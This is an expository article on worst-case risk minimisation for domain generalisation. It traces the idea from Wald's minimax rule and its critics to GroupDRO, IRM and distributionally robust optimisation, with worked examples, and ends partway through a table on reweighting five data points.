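# Worst-case risk minimisation for domain generalisation: from Wald's minimax rule to invariant risk minimisation and group distributionally robust optimisation

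## Learning from several domains and predicting in a new one

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources and then making predictions on a source it has never seen. A source may be a hospital, a country, a camera or a year of collection. Machine learning researchers call each source a domain, and researchers from causal inference usually call it an environment.

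The need is mostly practical, since few hospitals can supply a large, well-labelled training set but many would like to use the resulting model. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give this example in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic changes between training and use. They also describe wildlife monitoring, where biologists train a recogniser on pictures from one set of automatic cameras and then put up new cameras somewhere else. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, give an earlier example from blood tests, in which laboratories measure cells from each patient's blood and an expert slowly sorts them into types by hand. A classifier could do the sorting, but each patient is a separate domain, and the classifier must work on the next patient, whose mix of cells may look quite unlike anything in the training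 data.

### How pooled training picks up the background

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a neural network is trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learnt to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. A link of this kind, which holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere, is called a spurious correlation. The example of the cow on the beach goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which introduced a dataset from twenty camera traps. Each trap stays in one place, so the background hardly changes between pictures, and an animal that frequents one site is repeatedly photographed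 against the same scenery.

Arjovsky and colleagues add a second country to show how ordinary training leads a network to rely on the background. In the first country 80% of the cow pictures show pasture, and in the second 90% do. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that camels appear in desert equally often and that both countries supply the same number of pictures. A rule based only on the colour of the ground then classifies 85% of the pooled pictures correctly. Unless the network can recognise the animal's shape without error, it can lower its average error by giving the ground some weight, and training to minimise average error will tend to find that weight. In a third country, where only 10% of cows stand on grass and only 10% of camels on sand, the colour rule classifies only 10% of the pictures correctly.

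Pooling also discards the only evidence that the ground might be an unreliable predictor, which is that its link with the label changed from 80% to 90% between countries while the look of a cow presumably stayed the same. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose makers shuffled the work of different writers so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes. The shuffling also destroyed the record of what varies from writer to writer. Most methods in the field therefore start by keeping the domains separate and recording where each example came from.

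Larger models still have this problem, though its size is harder to judge. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match images with text, on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds. With no further training, CLIP got 74.5% right on average but only 51.3% on its worst combination of bird and background; for SigLIP 2 the figures were 72.4% and 50.9%. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected more natural cases, such as a person with an umbrella under a visibly sunny sky, which can lead a model to answer that it is raining. None of the 15 vision-language models they tested, all now dated, beat random guessing on the 124 original questions. But the questions came from the mistakes of one of those models, GPT-4o. It made 11,225 mistakes, and after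 a first screening by GPT-4o itself, human reviewers attributed 194 of them to a spurious correlation. The collection is therefore good evidence that such errors exist, but rather weak evidence of how common they are.

### Risk, ERM and the domain nobody has seen

Some notation makes the problem exact. Let $x$ be an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ its label. A domain $e$ is a probability distribution $P_e$ over pairs $(x, y)$. A predictor $f$ turns an input into a guess $f(x)$, and a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the guess is, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

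$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is just the error rate.

The default way to train is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It ignores which domain an example came from and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss over all the training data. If domain $e$ supplied $n_e$ of the $n$ examples, and $\hat R_e(f)$ is the average loss on those, ERM minimises

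$$\sum_{e \in E_{\text{train}}} \frac{n_e}{n}\, \hat R_e(f),$$

where $E_{\text{train}}$ is the set of training domains. Each domain counts in proportion to the data it happened to supply. This makes good sense as long as future examples come from the same mixture, and the usual guarantees for ERM assume that they do.

In domain generalisation, the test domain lies outside $E_{\text{train}}$, and the learner has no examples from it, labelled or unlabelled. In the closely related problem of domain adaptation, the learner has unlabelled inputs from the test domain during training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) set out this distinction in a comparison of learning problems in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. In the blood-test case, adaptation would mean refitting the classifier to the new patient's unsorted cells. Muandet and colleagues object that the laboratory would have to do this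 again for every patient. In domain generalisation, the laboratory would use one classifier for every patient without refitting it.

In domain generalisation, the learner cannot see how the new domain differs from the training domains. The opening example in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) is a common test in which a model is trained on sketches, cartoons and paintings and then has to classify photographs. In domain adaptation, the learner could study unlabelled photographs first.

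### The maximum, and the set it runs over

"Doing well on an unseen domain" still leaves open what to minimise. Wang and colleagues define the goal as the lowest expected error on the test domain, and Koh and colleagues typically look at average error when the test domains are new. A large part of the theory asks for something stricter:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in E} \; R_e(f).$$

The rule is to find, for each candidate predictor, the domain in $E$ where its risk is highest, and then to choose the candidate whose highest risk is lowest. A predictor's highest risk over $E$ is called its worst-case risk, and $E$ is called the uncertainty set. Abraham Wald introduced the rule into statistics in the 1930s and 1940s.

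Taking the maximum error across domains reveals failures that an average can hide. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 25% is compatible with no errors in three quarters of the domains and an error on every case in the remaining quarter. If the domains are hospitals, a predictor with that average could be wrong about every patient in a quarter of them.

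The difficulty is in $E$, because the learner has data from only some of the domains in it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes the maximum over every domain in the family, seen and unseen. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a set that covers all possible experimental conditions, including hypothetical ones such as an environment in which someone has switched off the Sun. They still do not allow every change, since in their worked example the mechanism that produces the label stays fixed, apart from the amount of noise in it.

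They could hardly do otherwise. Suppose $E$ really did contain every distribution, and take any predictor $f$ for a problem with two labels. One of the distributions in $E$ is the one where the true label is always the opposite of $f$'s guess, and there $f$ has an error of 100%. The same goes for every other predictor, so the maximum is equal for all of them and the minimum has nothing to choose between. (A predictor that tosses a fair coin does escape, with an error of 50% everywhere, which is the best available and no use to anyone.)

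More training domains do not help by themselves either. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) ask whether data from rich research hospitals can serve remote rural ones. They begin with a simple case in which all the observed populations are identical and the unobserved one differs markedly from them. There is then little reason to expect any lesson to carry over, however many populations the learner has seen. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) similarly gives negative results for unrestricted domains and positive ones when every domain must follow a particular bell-shaped form within each label. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) finds that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the need for an assumption linking the domains the learner saw to those it will face.

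The choice of $E$ therefore determines what we assume about new domains, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) states explicitly. One may assume that new domains are mixtures of the old ones, that they lie within some distance of them, that known transformations turn one domain into another, or that all domains share the same causal mechanism. A larger $E$ protects against more domains, but the smallest achievable worst-case risk cannot fall as $E$ grows, and a predictor may give up accuracy in ordinary domains to guard against one that never occurs.

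### Ways in which a domain can differ

In covariate shift, the simplest kind of change between domains, the inputs change but their relation to the label stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. After a hospital revises a treatment protocol, for example, the same readings may go with a different outcome, so a rule learned from earlier patients may no longer be correct.

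In another kind of shift, every group already appears in the training data, but some groups become more common when the model is used. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift. One of their examples is a model that identifies land use from satellite pictures, with an accuracy of 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Its overall accuracy would fall as the share of African pictures rose, even if nothing about the pictures from either region changed. Groups can also be labels, as when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another but its symptoms look the same at both.

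Real cases tend to mix these types of shift, and Butler and colleagues think that most shifts in healthcare are mixed. They use a fictional example to show why naming the type of shift is not enough to choose a remedy. A model that predicts sepsis fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there and reweight the data to correct for this, with little success. The second hospital turns out to use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have calibrated the measurements instead.

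The cow on the beach is similarly ambiguous, which may be why rival methods use it as an example. It can be described in three ways, each of which suggests a different set $E$. If the input is the whole picture, a cow on sand is still a cow, so only the distribution of inputs has changed. If the input is the background alone, the relation between input and label has changed, because sand used to indicate a camel. If the pictures are divided into four groups (cow on grass, cow on sand, camel on grass, camel on sand), the only change is that a group that was rare in training now has a larger share.

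### The same risks, three different choices

People who agree on $E$ can still disagree about which quantity to compare across domains. Some domains are harder than others for every predictor, so a large risk there may reflect the difficulty of the domain rather than a poor predictor. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the lowest risk that any allowed predictor reaches in a domain from the predictor's risk there. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the largest regret instead of the largest risk.

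An invented example has two domains, animal pictures taken by day and by night, and only three predictors to choose from. The night pictures are so blurred that no predictor has an error below 0.40 on them.

| Predictor | Risk by day | Risk by night | Average risk | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.55 | **0.30** | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 | **0.40** | 0.29 |
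| C | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.47 | **0.10** |

A has the lowest average error, but it is excellent by day and worse than a coin toss by night (if there are two kinds of animal). B has the lowest maximum error. Night is the worst domain for all three predictors, so the maximum depends only on the night error. Choosing B reduces that error from 0.47 to 0.40, but gives an error of 0.34 by day, where 0.05 was possible. C is the best choice by regret, because it is within 0.10 of the best achievable result in both domains, although it is the best in neither.

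The average column gives day and night equal weight, but ERM does so only if the two supply equal amounts of data. With these numbers, ERM would switch from A to C once night pictures made up more than about 56% of the training set, and from C to B above about 73%, so its choice depends on what data happened to be collected. For the other two criteria, Agarwal and Zhang construct one example in which minimising regret gives the more sensible choice and another in which, they say, minimising worst-case risk arguably does.

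Wald's minimax rule, the oldest position in this dispute, guards against the worst state of the world that the statistician considers possible. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) takes $E$ to be the set of all mixtures of a known list of groups and minimises the loss on the worst group. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain, hoping that it will also be optimal in new ones. Risk extrapolation extends $E$ beyond mixtures to include larger shifts of the kind seen between the training domains. Supporters of minimax regret still guard against the worst case but measure regret instead of loss, while others aim for good results in most domains rather than in the worst one. Defenders of pooled training cite experiments such as those of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which carefully tuned ERM performed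 about as well as eight methods designed to improve on it.

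## Wald's minimax rule and the early objections to it

The idea of minimising the largest error is older than Wald. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, traces it to the eighteenth century, when Johann Heinrich Lambert wanted to adjust survey measurements to minimise the largest remaining discrepancy, but admitted that he did not know how to do this in general. Lambert took the maximum over measurements he already had, whereas Wald took it over possible states of the world, assuming that the statistician knows only that the true state belongs to a given set.

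Abraham Wald trained as a geometer in Vienna, left Austria after the Nazi takeover of 1938 and became a statistician at Columbia University. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds that a 1939 paper already contained all the main concepts of Wald's theory, though not always under their later names. Wald extended the theory through the 1940s and collected it in the book *Statistical Decision Functions* in 1950. He died in a plane crash in India that December, so others conducted most of the debate about his rule.

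### Decisions, losses and risk

Statisticians in the 1930s worked mainly on two problems, testing a hypothesis and estimating a quantity. Wald wanted a single theory that would cover both of these and other problems. Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, gives the example of a manufacturer who must keep a product's quality between two limits and inspects a sample to decide whether the quality is too low, acceptable or too high.

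The theory has few ingredients. Let $\theta$ be the true state of the world, which fixes the distribution of the data $x$, and let $\Theta$ be the set of states that the statistician considers possible. A decision function $\delta$ assigns a decision to every data set that might turn up. A loss $W(\theta, d)$ measures how bad decision $d$ is when $\theta$ is true, and it is zero for a correct decision. Risk is defined as before, with a state in place of a domain and a decision function in place of a predictor:

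$$r(\theta, \delta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\,[W(\theta, \delta(x))].$$

In the 1950 book Wald also added the cost of collecting the data.

Two of the inputs to Wald's rule, the losses and the set $\Theta$ of possible distributions, come from outside the theory. Wald held that choosing the losses is neither a mathematical nor a statistical question, because it depends on the purpose of the investigation, although in industry one can often state them in money. He treated $\Theta$ as prior knowledge. In one of his examples, a test is adequate if the statistician knows that the data follow a normal distribution, but inadequate if $\Theta$ also contains distributions of other shapes. The rule therefore raised the question of which set to take the maximum over from the beginning, and Wald left that choice to the person who knows the application.

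Since risk varies with $\theta$, comparing two decision functions means comparing two curves. If one curve is never above the other and is below it for some $\theta$, there is no reason to use the worse function. Wald called a decision function admissible if no other beats it in this way. He thought one could scarcely argue against using only admissible functions, but there are usually many of them. One has lower risk if $\theta_1$ is true and another if $\theta_2$ is true, so the statistician needs a further principle to choose between them.

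One such principle is to weight the states by how plausible they are. These weights, which sum to one, form a prior $\pi$ on $\Theta$, and a decision function that minimises the average risk $\int r(\theta,\delta)\,d\pi(\theta)$ is a Bayes solution for $\pi$. Wald agreed that this would be very reasonable for anyone who had such weights, but he doubted that anyone could meaningfully construct them. He therefore defined the "best" decision function as the one with the smallest maximum risk over $\Theta$. He also said that other definitions were possible and that any definition would be somewhat arbitrary.

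### What Wald said for the rule

Wald's main argument in the lectures was that, under certain conditions, the minimax decision function has the same risk in every state. The statistician then knows the exact risk without knowing the true state, much as a 95% confidence interval has 95% coverage whatever the true value is. This is convenient, but the risk may be constant because it is needlessly high in most states, and critics soon produced such cases.

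Another argument came from game theory. Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, treated a statistical problem as a two-person game of the kind John von Neumann had analysed, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The statistician chooses $\delta$, Nature chooses $\theta$, and the statistician incurs the risk $r(\theta,\delta)$. Wald did not believe that Nature tries to make this risk large, but according to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, he wrote in 1950 that since Nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did.

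Giocoli calls this a timid defence, and that seems fair. An opponent in a real game gains by finding a strategy's weak point, so there is good reason to guard it, but not knowing what Nature has chosen gives no reason to expect that choice to fall on the weak point. Leonard Savage had worked alongside Wald during the war and became his most important critic. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) reports that Wald always put the rule forward without any motivation, saying only that it might appeal to some.

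### The least favourable prior

Wald rejected priors as descriptions of belief but used them constantly as mathematical tools, because the minimax rule turns out to be closely tied to one particular prior. An average of risks can never exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on the worst state. For any $\delta$, then, when a worst state exists,

$$\max_{\theta}\, r(\theta,\delta) \;=\; \max_{\pi} \int r(\theta,\delta)\,d\pi(\theta),$$

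and guarding against the worst state is the same as guarding against the worst set of weights.

For each prior $\pi$, let $B(\pi)$ be the lowest average risk that any decision function can reach when states are drawn from $\pi$. The prior with the largest $B(\pi)$ is called the least favourable prior, written $\pi_0$. Every decision function has a maximum risk of at least $B(\pi_0)$, because its maximum risk is at least its average risk under $\pi_0$. In well-behaved problems the minimax rule's maximum risk equals this bound, and the rule is then a Bayes solution for $\pi_0$.

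Schneeweiss gives one of Wald's results on which problems are well behaved. The result assumes that the loss is bounded, that the statistician can randomise between decisions, and that the set of decisions is compact when the distance between two decisions is the largest difference in loss between them in any state. (Roughly, a finite number of decisions can approximate all the others as closely as one likes.) Under these conditions, a minimax solution exists, every prior has a Bayes solution, and if there is a least favourable prior, the minimax solution is Bayes against it.

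Wald's earlier papers had also required the set of distributions to be compact, which excluded even the family of normal distributions with unit variance and any mean. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, dropped or weakened this condition. The normal family shows that a least favourable prior need not exist. Under squared error, the minimax estimate of the mean from a single observation is the observation itself, whose risk is 1 for every true mean. Against a normal prior with variance $\tau^2$, the lowest average risk is $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$. This approaches 1 as $\tau^2$ grows, but no prior reaches 1, so none is least favourable.

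A guessing game from Savage shows the connection with finitely many states. Three numbered coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and the player has to name the denomination of the odd one. A wrong guess carries a loss of 8, and looking at one coin first adds a loss of 1. There are six states, because any of the three coins may be the odd one and it may be of either denomination. A player who doesn't look can guess by tossing a fair coin, which gives an expected loss of 4 in every state. A better strategy is to look at one of the three coins at random and guess the opposite denomination. The guess is wrong only if the player looked at the odd coin, so the expected loss is $1 + 8/3$, or about 3.67, in all six states. No strategy has a lower average loss when the six states have equal weights. The equal weights are therefore least favourable, and the strategy is minimax.

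When the states are domains, the least favourable prior is a set of weights on domains, and it can be very lopsided. A domain gets no weight if the minimax rule's risk there is below the rule's maximum risk. In the earlier example of animal pictures taken by day and by night, the night pictures get all the weight.

### A proportion estimated from a hundred trials

The standard test case for the rule is estimating an unknown probability $p$ from $X$, the number of successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $p$. The loss is the squared error. Almost everyone uses the observed share $X/n$, whose risk is $p(1-p)/n$.

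To find the minimax estimator, consider estimators that add $a$ imaginary successes and $a$ imaginary failures to the data, $(X+a)/(n+2a)$. The risk is the variance plus the squared bias:

$$\frac{n\,p(1-p) + a^2(1-2p)^2}{(n+2a)^2} \;=\; \frac{a^2 + (n-4a^2)\,p(1-p)}{(n+2a)^2}.$$

The term in $p$ vanishes when $a = \sqrt n/2$. This gives the estimator

$$\frac{X+\sqrt n/2}{n+\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{with constant risk}\qquad \frac{1}{4(1+\sqrt n)^2}.$$

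It is also the Bayes solution for a prior with density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{a-1}$, and because its risk is constant, this proves it minimax. Any other rule's maximum risk is at least its average risk under that prior, which is at least the Bayes solution's average risk. Since the Bayes solution's risk is constant, its average equals its maximum. The prior is therefore least favourable.

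With $n = 100$ the estimator is $(X+5)/110$ and its risk is about 0.00207 for every $p$.

| True $p$ | Risk of $X/n$ | Risk of the minimax estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.40 | 0.00240 | 0.00207 |
| 0.30 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 0.20 | 0.00160 | 0.00207 |
| 0.10 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 |

The table is symmetric about $p = 0.5$, so the risks at 0.60 equal those at 0.40. The minimax estimator has lower risk when $p$ lies between about 0.29 and 0.71, by at most 17%. Outside that range $X/n$ has lower risk, and at $p = 0.01$ its risk is about a twentieth of the minimax estimator's. If a hundred trials produce no successes, the minimax estimate of $p$ is still 4.5%.

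The least favourable prior explains these results. It puts about 82% of its weight on values of $p$ between 0.29 and 0.71, so the minimax estimator suits someone who is fairly sure that $p$ is near the middle of its range. Someone who thinks all values are equally likely should prefer $X/n$, whose average risk is then 0.00167. Wald wanted a rule that did not need prior beliefs, but in this problem his rule gives the same estimate as a fairly informative prior that nobody chose on the basis of evidence.

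Herbert Robbins raised this example in his review of Wald's book for the American Mathematical Society (Robbins 1951, *Book Reviews*). He found it very hard to believe that the minimax estimate was superior here, and he thought the case by no means unusual. As $n$ grows, the range of $p$ in which the minimax estimator does better narrows around one half, and its advantage there shrinks too. Savage worked out a case with a very large sample, in which it does better only when $p$ is within about 0.04 of one half, and then by less than 1%. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Minimax statistical procedure* includes a general warning that the minimax principle does not always lead to a reasonable conclusion.

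Robbins thought that Bayes and minimax solutions represented extremes of optimism and pessimism about Nature, and that most statisticians fell somewhere in between, with vague feelings about which states are common. He valued the book for a theorem that does not depend on accepting the minimax rule. Under very general conditions, for any decision function, some Bayes solution has a risk at least as low in every state, so one loses nothing by considering only Bayes solutions.

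### Savage's charge of pessimism, and regret

Savage reviewed the same book in 1951. Giocoli's account of the review has him stating the rule in terms of a quantity that he called loss and defined differently from Wald. If $I(a,s)$ is the income from act $a$ in state $s$, Savage's loss is

$$L(a,s) = \max_{a'} I(a',s) - I(a,s),$$

which is regret, here a shortfall in income. This version of Wald's rule is the origin of minimax regret. Savage himself disliked the name, which he found charged with emotion and likely to suggest that the person eventually learns how large the shortfall was.

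He changed the definition because he thought that the rule was hopelessly pessimistic when applied to plain costs, and could lead people to ignore even extensive evidence. In his full version of the coin game, the player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. The player can't affect either payment, so both drop out of the regret and the sensible strategy is still minimax. But a player who minimises the largest total cost will announce "penny" every time without looking at anything, because the states with an odd penny are always the worst and this answer limits the cost in them.

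Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann found a case that is closer to prediction. After $n$ tosses of a coin with an unknown chance $p$ of heads, a person must name a number $\hat p$ and pay $(1-\hat p)^2$ if the next toss is heads or $\hat p^2$ if it is tails. The expected payment is

$$(\hat p-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Always naming one half has a risk of exactly $1/4$ whatever $p$ is. Any other strategy has a risk above $1/4$ when $p$ is one half, so the minimax strategy is to name one half and ignore the data, even after a million tosses. The second term is the same for every strategy. Regret removes it and leaves the squared error of the previous example, for which the minimax estimator does use the data.

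This reply only partly answers the charge of pessimism. In estimating a proportion, a person who knew $p$ could have zero loss, so regret equals loss and Robbins's complaint still stands. Savage accepted the example as a valid objection and added a simpler one, an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Betting and not betting can each lead to the same regret, so under the minimax regret rule one should toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet. Savage thought any reader in 1954 would simply bet against the engines becoming obsolete.

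Herman Chernoff pointed out that minimising the largest regret can also reverse the choice between two options when a third is added, even if the third is not chosen. Suppose that option P has a loss of 2 in one state and 6 in another, while Q has losses of 5 and 4. The largest regrets are 2 for P and 3 for Q, so without randomising one picks P. Now add a third option, R, with losses of 9 and 0. The lowest achievable loss in the second state falls to 0, the largest regrets for P, Q and R become 6, 4 and 7, and one switches to Q. Savage compared this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and orders duck instead of chicken. Minimising the largest loss doesn't have this defect, but it does let an unavoidable tax change the decision.

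Savage answered Chernoff by defending the rule only as a rule of thumb for certain circumstances, and he knew of nobody who claimed that it selects the best act. He found it attractive when the guaranteed limit on regret is small and other options could lead to a serious loss. Someone who follows it can then tell a confident adviser that they can lose only a trivial amount, which the adviser cannot say of his own plan. Savage thought that such cases are common because observations are often cheap compared with what is at stake. Giocoli reports that in the 1951 review Savage had also argued that the rule suits groups. One person can act on their own probabilities, but a committee whose members disagree has no obvious reason to favour one member's beliefs. By the second edition he had withdrawn even this qualified support, and his preface lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices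 of the statistics he had once hoped to justify.

### Giving up a little in the worst case

Most people would prefer a rule whose maximum risk is slightly above the smallest possible if its risk is much lower nearly everywhere else. Also in 1951, Robbins published a clear example of such a rule, which he called asymptotically subminimax. In his problem, each of $n$ quantities is either $+1$ or $-1$ and is measured with normal error of unit variance. The task is to decide the sign of every quantity, and the loss is the share of wrong answers. The minimax rule uses the sign of each measurement, which gives an expected error of 15.9% whatever the true signs are. Under its least favourable prior, the quantities are independent and each is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$.

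Robbins noticed that the average of the measurements is close to the share of positive quantities minus the share of negative ones, so it can be used to estimate both shares. One can then move the cut-off to require stronger evidence before declaring the rarer sign. When the two signs are equally common, this raises the error slightly, by an amount that vanishes as $n$ grows. For large $n$, the error falls to about 7% when one sign makes up 10% of the quantities, and to about 1% when it makes up 1%.

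It is harder to say in general how much worse a worst case one should accept. Savage discusses a suggestion by Jacob Wolfowitz, Wald's student and collaborator, that there is some small amount of income a person does not mind losing. Applied literally and repeatedly, this would make all incomes equivalent. Wolfowitz did not mean it for repeated use, but Savage still objects that the amount would be ill defined and a matter of taste.

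In some problems, comparing maximum risks gives hardly any guidance. Suppose that one must decide whether a mean is above zero, and either mistake incurs a loss of 1. As the true mean approaches zero from either side, the probability that a given test declares it positive approaches the same number $a$. The probability of error then approaches $a$ on one side and $1-a$ on the other, and one of these is at least a half. So no test has a maximum risk below one half, and tossing a coin without looking at the data is minimax. The sensible test, which uses the sign of the sample mean, is also minimax, so the rule gives no reason to prefer it. By the end of the 1960s statisticians knew that this was typical of a very broad class of problems, in which one chooses among several hypotheses, each kind of error has a fixed loss and there is no useful prior knowledge. In these problems the minimax procedure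 is either not unique, or unique but useless. Requiring the procedure to be unbiased helps in some cases, but in others it excludes every procedure or leaves only poor ones.

Robbins and the statistician I. J. Good proposed a way to use the vague feelings that lie between knowing a prior and knowing nothing. The statistician specifies a set $\Gamma$ of priors that fit what is known and minimises the largest average risk over that set:

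$$\min_\delta\; \max_{\pi\in\Gamma}\; \int r(\theta,\delta)\,d\pi(\theta).$$

This is called Gamma-minimax. If $\Gamma$ contains a single prior, it gives the Bayes solution, and if $\Gamma$ contains every prior, it gives Wald's rule. Suppose that in the problem with a hundred trials we know only that $p$ is at most 0.2 with probability at least 0.9. The worst average risk of $X/n$ is then $0.9\times 0.0016 + 0.1\times 0.0025$, or 0.00169, which is below the 0.00207 of Wald's estimator. $X/n$ keeps this advantage until the guaranteed probability drops to about 0.48, so even weak knowledge about which states are common is enough to reverse the choice.

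## From unknown parameters to unknown data distributions

In the standard examples of Wald's theory, the unknown state is a number, such as the chance of success in a trial, that determines the data's distribution. In machine learning, the distribution itself is usually unknown. Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958) took the maximum over distributions instead of numbers. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) report in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the field widely regards Scarf's work on this problem as the first on distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises worst-case risk over a set of distributions.

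### Ordering stock with a known mean and variance

A newsvendor has to order papers before knowing the demand. Each paper costs $c$, sells for $p$ and is worthless if unsold. With a known demand distribution, the best order is the quantity that demand stays below with probability $\eta = 1 - c/p$. Scarf's newsvendor knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand, and wants the highest expected profit under the worst distribution with those two values. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give the solution:

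$$q^* = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta - 1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}},$$

as long as $\eta$ is above $\sigma^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. Below that level the newsvendor should order nothing.

Suppose a newspaper costs 2 and sells for 10, and demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 30. Then $\eta = 0.8$ and the order is 122.5. Under the worst distribution for this order, demand is 85 with probability 0.8 and 160 with probability 0.2, and the expected profit is 680. No other order guarantees as much.

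Demand that takes only two values is unrealistic, and critics have objected that the rule guards against an artificial case at the expense of more likely ones. Das and colleagues answer that the order matters in practice, not the worst-case distribution. If demand were normally distributed, the best order here would be about 125, which is nearly the same as Scarf's. The two orders differ more when the cost of a paper is very low or very high. At a cost of 0.10, Scarf's rule gives an order of 248 and the normal model gives 170. At 9.50, Scarf's rule gives zero and the normal model gives 51. Das and colleagues also show that Scarf's order is optimal, at every price, for one heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance. A seller who expects occasional enormous demand therefore has a reason to use the rule, but other sellers who use it will overstock whenever margins are high.

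### Robust optimisation

Scarf kept the expected profit and made only the distribution uncertain. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, does without probabilities altogether. It chooses a decision $x$ to minimise the largest loss over a set $Z$ of possible values of the unknown quantities:

$$\min_x \; \max_{z\in Z} \; \ell(x,z).$$

Kuhn and colleagues motivate this by noting that planners seldom know the distribution, and that even when they do, averaging over many uncertain quantities can take far too much computation. Few people took up the idea until the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui, Arkadi Nemirovski and others developed it into a field. The approach's drawback is that it treats every value in $Z$ equally, however unlikely.

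Robust optimisation is also a form of DRO in which the uncertainty set contains every distribution on $Z$, since the worst of these distributions puts all its probability on the worst value. If $Z$ is a set of training examples, the learner would minimise the loss on the single hardest example, which may well be mislabelled.

Fixing the mean and variance, as Scarf did, gives a smaller set, but very different distributions can share both, and collecting more data does not remove the implausible ones. Researchers therefore turned to balls, sets that contain every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. Shrinking the radius to zero gives ordinary training. In supervised learning the idea goes back to Bagnell (2005), who let the test distribution differ from the training distribution by a bounded amount and built a method that could wrap around many existing learning algorithms.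 Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) cite him as an early source for the kind of ball they analyse in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*

### Reweighting five data points

That ball uses an f-divergence, which measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from the training distribution $P$. It needs a convex function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(1)=0$, and the ball of radius $\delta$ is

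$$\Big\{\,Q \;:\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\varphi(dQ/dP)\big] \le \delta\,\Big\},$$

where $dQ/dP$ is the ratio of the two probabilities at each point and $Q$ may put probability only where $P$ does. Choosing $\varphi(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\varphi(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence. With $N$ training examples whose losses are $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_N$, the ratios are simply weights $r_i$, and the worst-case risk is

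$$\max_{r}\; \frac1N\sum_i r_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_i \varphi(r_i)\le\delta,\quad \frac1N\sum_i r_i = 1,\quad r_i\ge 0.$$

A simpler restriction is a cap on the weights. If no example may count for more than $1/\alpha$ times its usual share, the worst case is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. This average is the conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance. It also has a formula that avoids sorting the losses, which Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, state in terms of the confidence level $1-\alpha$:

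$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_t\Big\{\,t + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $t$ is the loss at the boundary between the worst fraction and the rest.

Suppose a predictor has losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on five training examples. The table gives the share of the weight each example receives in the worst case.

| Uncertainty set | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 4 | Loss 10 | Worst-case risk |
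|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Pearson ball, $\delta=0.1$ | 14% | 16% | 18% | 20% | 32% | 5 |
| Pearson ball, $\delta=0.4$ | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% | 44% | 6 |
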